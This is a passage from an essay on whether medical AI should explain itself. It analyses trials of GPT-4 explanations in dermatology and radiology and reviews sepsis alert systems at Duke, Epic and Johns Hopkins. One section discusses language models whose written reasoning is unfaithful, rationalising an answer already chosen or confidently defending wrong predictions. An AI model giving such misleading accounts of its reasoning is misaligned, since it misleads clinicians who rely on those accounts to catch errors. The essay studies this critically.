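Written explanations produced the highest total accuracy of any format. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would increase total accuracy whenever the model was right in more than about 58% of cases, and this model was right in 83%. An app developer who considered only total accuracy would therefore choose the format that left users least able to catch the model's errors.

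AI mainly helped participants avoid false alarms. Across all formats, they became 11.1 points better at recognising harmless moles but only 0.5 points better at recognising melanomas, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Lay people also responded to poor explanations. Three dermatologists had rated how correct each explanation was and how well it supported a diagnosis. When the prediction was right but the explanation was poor, participants gained about 11 points more from text than from heat maps, and about 9 points more than from similar images.

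A lay reader can check the text against the picture and still be misled. In one example, the image model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation supported the diagnosis by noting that the two halves of the mole did not match. Melanomas are often asymmetrical, but so are some harmless moles. A reader who looked at the photograph would have found the observation plausible and the diagnosis convincing. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely described signs that were absent, but often cited criteria that the picture met only in part.

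### Primary care physicians and wrong predictions

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most photographs showed one of four diseases, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease, and the rest showed one of 30 other conditions. The physicians could not examine the patients or see their medical histories. The model was right in about 79% of cases.

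Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised that rate by an average of 21.5 points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with written explanations, the smallest gain of the four formats. But the confidence interval for the difference between those two formats runs from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better, so these results don't show that written explanations make physicians less accurate. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same gains from the published article and describes the difference as not significant.

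Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format, and Xu and colleagues concluded that experienced physicians resist bad advice. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. That may be true of some physicians, but in this experiment the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong.

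Wrong advice can lower accuracy only where a physician would otherwise have been right. The 153 physicians received about 380 wrong predictions. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have answered only about 44 of those cases correctly without AI, or 11 in each of the four explanation groups. Only about half of the physicians recorded an unaided answer before they saw the advice, so even fewer answers could be seen to change from right to wrong. A physician who switched from her own wrong diagnosis to the model's would have followed bad advice without changing her score. Lay participants, by contrast, were right about 70% of the time, and because they had only two options, every switch to a wrong prediction replaced a correct answer.

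The physicians also rejected much of the model's good advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, compared with 79% for the model. When the model was right, they therefore put its suggestion first in at most about four cases in ten. The correct disease appeared somewhere among their three diagnoses in about 60% of cases, so they often listed it second or third. People who seldom adopt a model's first choice will also seldom adopt its mistakes, so avoiding those mistakes does not show that they can tell good advice from bad.

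Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, those who answered correctly only when the model was right. This measure does not separate deference from lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of missing every case the model got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had lower accuracy without AI. Among lay people who ignored all advice, 16% of those with 60% accuracy would miss both photographs the model got wrong, compared with 4% of those with 80% accuracy.

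The best evidence that experience protects physicians from the model's errors comes from a comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as a sign that clinical practice makes doctors better at judging an explanation. Both groups saw the same photographs, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain the difference. But the students may have relied on the AI more because they knew less and had less reason to prefer their own answers. To measure resistance to the model's errors directly, researchers would have to count how often people replaced their own diagnosis with the model's wrong one.

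Written explanations may also have helped the physicians judge their own accuracy. With these explanations, physicians who were more confident tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), while without AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.08). This could be valuable in primary care, because a physician who knows she is guessing can refer the patient to a dermatologist. Among lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the model was wrong.

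In another experiment, explanations made dermatologists slightly more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study from 2025, tested 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with a model's predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 became less accurate.

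### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported a clearer benefit for specialists. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each from a New England Journal of Medicine teaching series. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

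Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI, while the others read advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The short answer gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The ranked list gave five diagnoses with a brief argument for or against each. The step-by-step format gave one diagnosis and a longer account of the evidence. The researchers kept GPT-4's errors in the advice.

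| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Where the last column has two figures, the first is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the second for wrong diagnoses with an incorrect one. In the step-by-step format, every wrong diagnosis came with an incorrect explanation.

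Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those shown short answers (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues attribute this mainly to physicians being better able to judge whether the advice was correct, and so whether to follow it. But the two groups followed wrong advice about equally often. If better judgment of the advice were the main reason, the step-by-step group should have followed wrong advice less often.

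A simpler explanation is that the step-by-step group received better advice. Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning changed some of its diagnoses, so it was right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. Based on the published percentages and group sizes, radiologists in the step-by-step group averaged an estimated 14.8 correct answers in the 16 cases where the advice was right, and those in the short-answer group averaged about 13.3 in 15. The difference is about 1.4 cases out of 20, which accounts for the step-by-step group's whole advantage of 7.2 points.

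About 4.4 of those points come from the additional correct suggestion. The other 2.8 come from radiologists following correct suggestions in 92% of cases instead of 89%. When the advice was wrong, both groups gave about the same number of correct answers. The step-by-step group had four such cases and the short-answer group had five, so the step-by-step group's rate was a little higher. But the formats produced errors in different cases, and some cases were easier than others, which could explain the difference.

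The radiologists also did not seem to check the steps closely. When the model's diagnosis was right, those who were shown step-by-step reasoning followed it more than 90% of the time, whether or not the explanation was correct. If they had checked each step, they should have hesitated more when the explanation was faulty.

Spitzer and colleagues tried twice to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice. First, they kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. The reported percentages are consistent with eight such cases. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI. The step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. The researchers reasonably object that this comparison excludes the cases in which AI support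 made the most difference. The high accuracy also suggests that nearly all the remaining advice was correct. If so, the comparison provides little evidence about whether reasoning exposes errors.

In their second attempt, the researchers used a regression to adjust for whether each of the model's diagnoses and explanations was correct. The radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step format as with the short answer. This is evidence that the format itself helped, perhaps because the reasoning made correct advice more convincing. But there were only 20 cases, so the estimate depends heavily on which ones the model got wrong in each format. In another analysis, which adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the 7.2-point advantage fell to 7.0 points and was no longer statistically significant.

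Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed most of GPT-4's wrong first choices. This is surprising, because doctors normally consider several diagnoses, and Ud Din and colleagues had hoped that showing alternatives would make clinicians compare them. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses because the five listed look like a complete set. Length cannot explain the difference from the step-by-step format, since the list averaged 209 words and the step-by-step reasoning 189. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with the step-by-step format, and some of the extra errors may have been harder to spot.

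Xu and colleagues held the prediction constant and changed only what accompanied it, so their design is the better test of an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues let the diagnosis change along with the format. Their short answer also averaged 63 words and often included a sentence or two of reasoning, so they compared a long explanation with a short one, not with a bare diagnosis.

The estimates are also compatible, because the confidence interval for physicians in the dermatology trial includes a benefit of up to 4.4 points from written explanations, and the interval for radiologists starts at 0.3. The results fit either a small benefit in both settings or a real difference between radiologists working in their own field and primary care physicians naming skin diseases they rarely recognised.

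### Giving advice before or after the doctor's own judgement

Committing to their own diagnosis first might make doctors less likely to accept a wrong one because of an AI's explanation. Xu and colleagues tested this in both their experiments. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice and could then revise it. The other half saw the advice immediately, answered, and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

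The order made no significant difference to accuracy by the end of the second round. Accuracy differed between the two orders by 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 points among physicians. Showing the advice first increased the share of people whom the researchers classed as deferential. The increase averaged 8.4 points among lay people, which was not significant, and reached 19.0 points among physicians who read written explanations. The 19.0-point figure compares two groups of about 20 physicians each and relies on the measure that counts physicians with little knowledge as deferential.

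The preprint's abstract stated that showing AI suggestions first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, on Stanford University's list of publications, says instead that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The evidence supports only the weaker statement. Columbia DBMI nevertheless told readers that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

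Showing clinicians the AI's advice first did no obvious harm in a trial with 70 participants. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a customised version of GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis, compared it with the clinician's, and summarised where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with only their usual reference materials scored 75%. Both groups that used the AI also read the summary, so the trial does not separate the effect of order from that of the written comparison.

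Showing advice early may also help. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis may ignore a better one. Seeing advice early may therefore help doctors who mostly reject good advice, as the primary care physicians did. If doctors mostly accept bad advice, asking for their own diagnosis first is more likely to help. It also leaves a record of what they thought without AI, which a hospital could use to find out which mistake its own doctors tend to make.

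### Why a written explanation may be unfaithful

The explanations in the dermatology trial could not describe how the image model reached its diagnoses, because GPT-4V wrote them without access to that model's calculations. The researchers sent GPT-4V each photograph with the image model's diagnosis and asked for the reason. If the image model had called a mole a melanoma because a doctor had placed a ruler beside it, GPT-4V would still have written about the mole's border and colour.

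The instructions also gave GPT-4V little opportunity to express doubt. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of, give its reasons in bullet points and say nothing else, without inviting it to report when the image did not support the diagnosis. GPT-4V therefore defended wrong predictions with the same kind of confidence as right ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, so part of the harm to lay people may come from the instructions rather than from written explanations in general.

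In the radiology trial, GPT-4 wrote both the diagnosis and the explanation, which makes a faithful explanation possible but does not guarantee it. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each new token depends on those before it. If the model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can affect the answer, which is why asking for steps often improves accuracy. But the model also performs a large calculation for every token, and almost none of it appears in the text. The model may favour one diagnosis from the start and then write steps that lead to it.

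Spitzer and colleagues give an example that shows a further problem. A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for several years had a mass behind that eye and many more in her liver. GPT-4's step-by-step answer begins with the correct diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that has spread, and then lists the supporting findings, so the list cannot have helped to produce the diagnosis. Every finding on the list also appears in the written description of the case, so a radiologist reading the answer could not tell whether GPT-4 had used the scan at all.

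Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the input, for example by adding a note to a patient's record that another doctor suspects pneumonia. If the model changes its diagnosis to pneumonia but its reasoning mentions only the cough and fever, the reasoning has left out the note that changed the diagnosis. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which models' displayed reasoning did not always match how they had reached their answers. Their paper discusses recent models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, so the problem did not end with GPT-4.

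Users of these newer models may be even further from the model's calculation. Lack and colleagues point out that many products hide the full reasoning and show only a label such as "analysing" or a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model. A doctor who reads such a summary sees one model's account of another model's text, and that text may itself misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

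An unfaithful explanation can still help a doctor check a diagnosis, but it does not help her check how the model reached it. The findings in the eye case support a melanoma however GPT-4 arrived at it, and a radiologist can confirm each of them. When a chest X-ray model mistook signs of age in the bones for pneumonia, the heat map at least showed colour over the bones. A language model asked to justify the same output might describe haziness in the lungs, and the doctor would lose the only visible clue that something was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues concede that unfaithful explanations are of little help in verifying a model's reasoning, which is in some tension with their view that reading the reasoning is what helped the radiologists.

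### Persuasive wording and visible reasoning

Making explanations sound less persuasive might reduce over-reliance. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 lay people recruited online. Each participant judged either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. All saw predictions from GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, that were right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the predictions, while others also saw explanations that the researchers had told GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

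None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right. But people followed the predictions more often when they read explanations, and the increase was clearest for the neutral ones. The extremely persuasive style didn't increase this any further, perhaps because people found it suspicious, and it made them slower to decide. Explanations can therefore persuade people even when they are plainly worded.

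Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones and found that reliance on the wrong ones had risen at least as much as reliance on the right ones. This explains why following a fairly accurate model more often did not make people more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose even though participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which doctors seldom do. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but the result agrees with what happened to the lay people judging moles.

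All these experiments with written explanations used GPT-4 or closely related models. The version in the radiology trial dates from February 2024, and the radiologists read its advice in late 2025. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with more recent models and compared the texts. They found no reason to expect very different results, but did not show the newer texts to participants.

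With a more accurate model, written explanations would look even better on average. If lay people responded to right and wrong predictions about moles as they did in the dermatology trial, a model that was right 95% of the time would raise their accuracy by 11.7 points with written explanations and 7.4 points with predictions alone. But the few remaining errors would still be harder to catch with explanations, and users who had seen the model succeed so often might check it less.

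Lack and colleagues argue that visible reasoning makes this worse. A system that shows steps such as identifying and weighing the relevant facts appears to think, and people may then find it natural to let it decide. To defer to it, users must also believe that it knows more than they do. They think this belief is encouraged by claims that AI outperforms doctors, which often rest on weak evidence. Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging the practice of asking models to give users reasons for their outputs.

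Their paper argues its case without an experiment, and the trials support it only in part. Lay people deferred more when they read written explanations, but the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw short answers. Banning written reasons would also take away something specialists can use, because they can check whether the findings in the text are on the scan. The case for withholding reasons is stronger for patients using an app at home, who may confirm that a mole is asymmetrical without knowing that asymmetry alone proves little.

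## Sepsis alerts that clinicians use without an explanation

Some hospitals use models that give clinicians no reasons for their outputs. In November 2018, the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a large neural network that estimates which patients are about to develop sepsis. Sepsis is an inflammatory response to infection that can cause organ failure. About one in five patients admitted to the hospital developed it, and about one in ten of those died there. Prompt treatment improves patients' chances, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing.

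*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes why the team that built the system did not try to explain its predictions. US rules promote the same treatment whatever caused the sepsis, so the team saw little need to explain a high score. Specialists use conflicting definitions of sepsis and often disagree about whether a particular patient has it, so there was no agreed reasoning for an explanation to match. The team also expected a neural network to predict better than a model that people could understand.

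The argument that doctors don't need an explanation because sepsis treatment is standard is only partly convincing. Knowing why a score is high wouldn't change which antibiotics a doctor gives a patient who has sepsis, but it might help her recognise when the score is wrong and the patient doesn't need antibiotics.

### What Duke put in place of explanations

The project began in 2016 with a proposal from doctors who treated these patients. An earlier alert had failed. It popped up more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The doctors also thought that most failures in sepsis care happened after someone had noticed the problem, because the official treatment rules require dozens of steps within six hours. The team therefore designed most of the software to track whether each patient had received each step, and explaining the score would not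 have helped staff avoid missing any.

The team trained the model on Duke's own records and tested it there. Its AUC was 0.88 on held-out patients from 2014 and 2015, and 0.94 on emergency visits from March to August 2018. Clinicians reviewed patients' charts to help choose the threshold for high risk. The system ran silently for three months before the launch, and only four clinicians who had helped design it could see its output. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance, appointed outside experts to monitor safety, and discussed turning the system off if care did not improve.

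A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watched a tablet that showed patients with a risk above 60% in red, and phoned the emergency physician in charge of each one. The physician, who never saw the score, decided whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis. Only 20% of the patients shown in red had sepsis, so a physician who decided against treatment would usually be right. Sepsis is dangerous enough to justify phoning about five patients to find one who has it, but the alert alone would be a poor reason to give all five antibiotics.

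The nurses soon added an unplanned step. Before phoning, they read through the patient's record so that they could present the whole case and answer the physician's questions. Physicians therefore heard a nurse's reasons for thinking that the patient might be ill, not the model's reasons for the score. Sendak and colleagues concluded that a model's outputs do not need to be explainable but that clinical decisions do need a justification, and that getting from an output to a justified decision takes a lot of work.

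A nurse who opens a record because of an alert may look for signs that support it, as GPT-4V did when it justified wrong diagnoses of moles. Unlike GPT-4V, she can decide that the evidence is weak and tell the physician. Sendak and colleagues observed that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted later, but they did not measure how often a call led a physician to treat someone who did not have sepsis.

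### A one-page summary of the model

The team also wrote a one-page document called "Model Facts", laid out like a medicine label. According to the page, the model estimates the probability that a patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. The page also gives validation results and lists suitable and unsuitable uses. Clinicians may use the score to pick out patients for further assessment, but not to diagnose sepsis or guide its treatment.

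The warnings advise against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because nobody had trained or tested it on patients there. They also caution that it might be less accurate for patients who develop sepsis more than once during a long stay, and that it gives no rationale for high scores. They advise staff to stop using it if colleagues raise concerns about its use or if its performance deteriorates.

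The page covers much of what the Dutch clinicians in Mingels's interviews asked for, and it could prevent misuse that a feature attribution would not expose. It cannot help a doctor decide whether the score is right for a patient who does fit the description. Sendak and colleagues do not report whether staff read the page or whether it changed what they did.

### Results since the launch

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, reports that Duke has doubled how often it completes the official treatment steps due within three hours. This is weak evidence for the model because Duke introduced the phone calls, the tracking software, new training and a supervising committee at the same time. The tracking alone might explain much of the gain. The result also doesn't show whether more patients survived.

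The model itself has performed well elsewhere. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of a community health system, Summa Health, and found AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960. Another measure, roughly the average share of alerts that are correct as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, ranged from 0.177 to 0.252. A model can therefore rank patients very well and still be wrong in most of its alerts, because so few of the patients it screens have sepsis. The visits were from 2020 and 2021, and the study tested only the model's predictions, not whether patients received better care.

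### The Epic model at Michigan

Many American hospitals use Epic Systems' electronic record software, and hundreds of them adopted its sepsis model. The model's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63.

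Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model gave no alert for 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays altogether, and about 12% of those alerts were correct. Most of the correct alerts added little to what staff knew, because the patient received antibiotics promptly anyway. Only 183 alerts, or one in 38, identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

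In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, including cases they had already recognised. Epic's figures were correct for this definition, and Singh did not accuse the company of miscalculating, but the definition was of little use to a hospital.

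Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a higher alert threshold would suit physicians and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases than the 67% missed at the threshold studied. Nor would changing the threshold improve the AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

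Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* how much the model's apparent accuracy depended on timing. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and counted only predictions made before a given point. Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Correct alerts |
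|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had begun to act, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Early predictions also have fewer test results to draw on, which may explain part of the drop in performance. But in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had started some form of treatment or testing before patients met the criteria for sepsis, so an alert could have helped most before clinicians began to act.

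Epic's model, the one that failed, had a form that was easier to interpret than Duke's. It was a logistic regression, like the Pittsburgh team's final choice for pneumonia, although Epic kept its model proprietary. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. A doctor who saw an antibiotic order listed as a reason for the alert would have known at once that the alert was based on her own decision. An explanation could therefore have exposed a serious flaw at the bedside, and a developer could have found it in the list of inputs before any hospital installed the model. Measuring the flaw's effect still required thousands of patient records.

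### What has changed since 2021

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more consistent definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust the model to their own past patients before using it. It combines many decision trees, so it is harder to interpret than the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. They set the alert threshold in each system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

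| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in every system. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and at most 14% of its alerts were correct. The new version kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90. Epic therefore appears to have fixed the worst problem while making the model less readable. The better definition and the local adjustment probably explain some of the improvement, so this is not a clean comparison between simple and complex models.

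The table also shows why a hospital cannot rely on another hospital's figures. A score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not in the other three systems. A higher AUC does not guarantee more reliable alerts either. Of every 1,000 patients in Oregon, 64 have sepsis. The model flags 38 of them and about 112 of the 936 patients without sepsis, so about a quarter of its alerts are correct. At MetroHealth, the model wrongly flags a smaller share of patients without sepsis, but only 18 in 1,000 patients have sepsis. It flags 11 of them and about 39 others, so only about a fifth of its alerts are correct.

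The model cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the test at Michigan left out 30% of sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Alerts may have prompted some of those orders and so made the model look more accurate, though the rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals introduced the model. The study did not examine whether patients did better. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

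### TREWS and its unread explanations

Johns Hopkins University developed another sepsis system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Unlike Sepsis Watch, it sends alerts directly to the clinicians who treat the patient. They open a page in the patient's record and confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or postpone the decision. The page also lists the measurements the model used and puts a star beside the most important ones. To choose which measurements to star, the software replaces each value with the population average and checks how much the predicted risk changes. The stars are therefore a feature attribution, though without numbers.

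For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. None fully understood how the model worked, and some wrongly believed that, like the hospital's previous alert, it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. They did not think that knowing the logic behind an individual alert would change their decisions. Most of their trust came from seeing how the system behaved with different patients, from colleagues' recommendations and from studies of its accuracy. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those studies were similar to his or her own.

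These interviews are better evidence of what clinicians need to adopt a system than of what they need to catch its errors. The clinicians had little time to explore the stars, so they hadn't used the explanations enough to judge whether they were useful. People who believe a model checks fixed limits may also misjudge which patients it will get wrong. Several clinicians worried that colleagues would let the tool decide and stop assessing patients for themselves.

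The designers made the alerts easier to check by delaying them. At the hospital's request, TREWS alerted only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so that a doctor at the bedside could see something wrong. The delay shortens the warning that a prediction is supposed to provide. When interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, the clinicians mentioned clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis, but did not ask for a better explanation.

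Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the 31,591 TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic model in 2023. The commentary attributes much of the difference to clinicians' role in designing TREWS, but notes that the systems differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. A simpler possible explanation is that clinicians are more likely to respond to a system whose alerts are more often correct.

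The outcome study of TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at the five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

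This result is encouraging, but every patient in the comparison had an alert. The study compared fast responses with slow or missing ones and had no comparison group from hospitals without TREWS. Clinicians may respond faster on quiet shifts, when all care is better, or to patients with typical symptoms, who may be easier to treat. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the records contain. The study also did not isolate the effect of the stars, because the alerts in both groups included them.

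Few randomised trials have tested sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts had measured real-world outcomes. One of the three was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, where 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when the hospital used the alert, compared with about 60% under usual care.

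### The case for validation over explanation

Alex John London, the philosopher who pointed to doctors' long use of aspirin, argued in 2019 that a model that has proved accurate and beneficial should not need an explanation, since drugs don't need one. Doctors know little about the causes of many diseases, and their theories about how treatments work are often wrong, so they already base many decisions on observed results without understanding the mechanism. When a rigorous test and a plausible theory disagree, the test is usually the better guide.

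In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, takes a similar view. He says that nobody fully knows how most of the 4,900 routinely prescribed drugs work, but doctors use them because trials have shown that they help. He argues that "judicious testing should be enough" for models too. Sendak and colleagues add the example of laboratory tests. Most doctors don't know exactly how a blood test works, but they know how often it gives false results, and they rely on regulators and laboratory specialists for the rest.

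Shah also argues that an explanation can discourage doctors from using a good model. He describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. Doctors who saw this might distrust the prediction, even though it was accurate and the right response was just to call the family. For that purpose, he says, doctors need to know only that nine of the last ten such predictions were correct.

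His example is weaker than it seems. If someone has already sent for a priest, the staff probably know the patient is dying and have probably called the family. The prediction is accurate because it reflects their own judgement, just as the first Epic model's alerts often followed the doctors' own orders. A doctor who distrusted the model after seeing the explanation would have noticed a real problem that a record of nine correct predictions out of ten would have hidden.

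### Replies from those who want explanations

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and finds no consensus or trend towards one. Several of the replies it collects concern the comparison between medical AI and drugs.

A physician at Duke who knows that 20% of red flags are correct still has to find out whether the one for her patient is. Critics of comparing black-box models to drugs like lithium point out that a doctor who prescribes lithium without knowing how it works does know why she chose it for this patient. She can decide against it if the trials included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can make the same judgment about a black box by comparing her patient with the people in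 its training data.

That answer covers patients who are visibly unlike the training population, but not a patient who belongs to it and has a misleading test result. An explanation could show that the score depended on that result, as in the earlier example of the botched kidney test. Without one, a doctor would have to read the record and examine the patient, but for sepsis she should do that anyway.

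Models can also stop working when conditions change, whereas a drug that works in one hospital will usually work in the next. The review cites an eye-disease model that did better than specialists during development but could not grade many images taken in a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. The Epic model's record supports this reply. Its first version had AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

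But explanations for individual patients are a poor remedy for this problem. Blackman and Veerapen note that a model's explanations can be sensible even when its predictions are wrong in a new place. A hospital detects a decline by repeatedly comparing predictions with what happened to patients. Duke's developers kept a screen in their office that showed the model's current output, and they remained responsible for the system after the pilot because, they said, "we built it, we own it". A hospital that buys a model has to assign that responsibility to someone who did not build it.

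The strongest objection to the comparison with drugs is that regulators require trials before a company can sell a new drug, while hospitals commonly install prediction models without checking them even on their own patients. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic model before the Michigan researchers published their test. The comparison therefore supports using a black box only if it has passed tests comparable to drug trials, and few sepsis models have. Ghassemi and colleagues had also asked for thorough validation.

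### How far a hospital's trust can stand in for a clinician's understanding

At Duke, a physician could reasonably act on a nurse's call without knowing anything about neural networks. The nurse asked only for a closer look at the patient, which takes a few minutes and does little harm if the alert is false. The physician could check the alert against evidence that did not come from the model. People at the hospital had measured how often the alerts were right, and a committee that met monthly could change the system.

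If any of these conditions is missing, clinicians need more than the alert. Following a model's recommendation of a particular sepsis treatment is riskier than visiting the bedside. When an alert comes before any symptoms, the doctor has nothing to examine, and the TREWS clinicians wanted trial evidence before they would act on such an alert. Sepsis alerts are also easier to judge from experience than most predictions. Sepsis usually becomes apparent within hours or days, so a physician can learn within weeks how often the alerts are right, which isn't possible with a model that predicts events a year away.

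Hospitals also have to earn clinicians' trust through work that clinicians rarely see. At the bedside, an alert from a carefully tested system looks much the same as one from a system that the hospital switched on because it came with the software. A doctor doesn't need to understand the model to tell them apart, but she does need to know whether anyone has tested it on her hospital's patients, when they last did so, and how many alerts were correct. A hospital could print those three facts beside every alert, and they would be more useful to her than an explanation that puts a star next to the heart rate.

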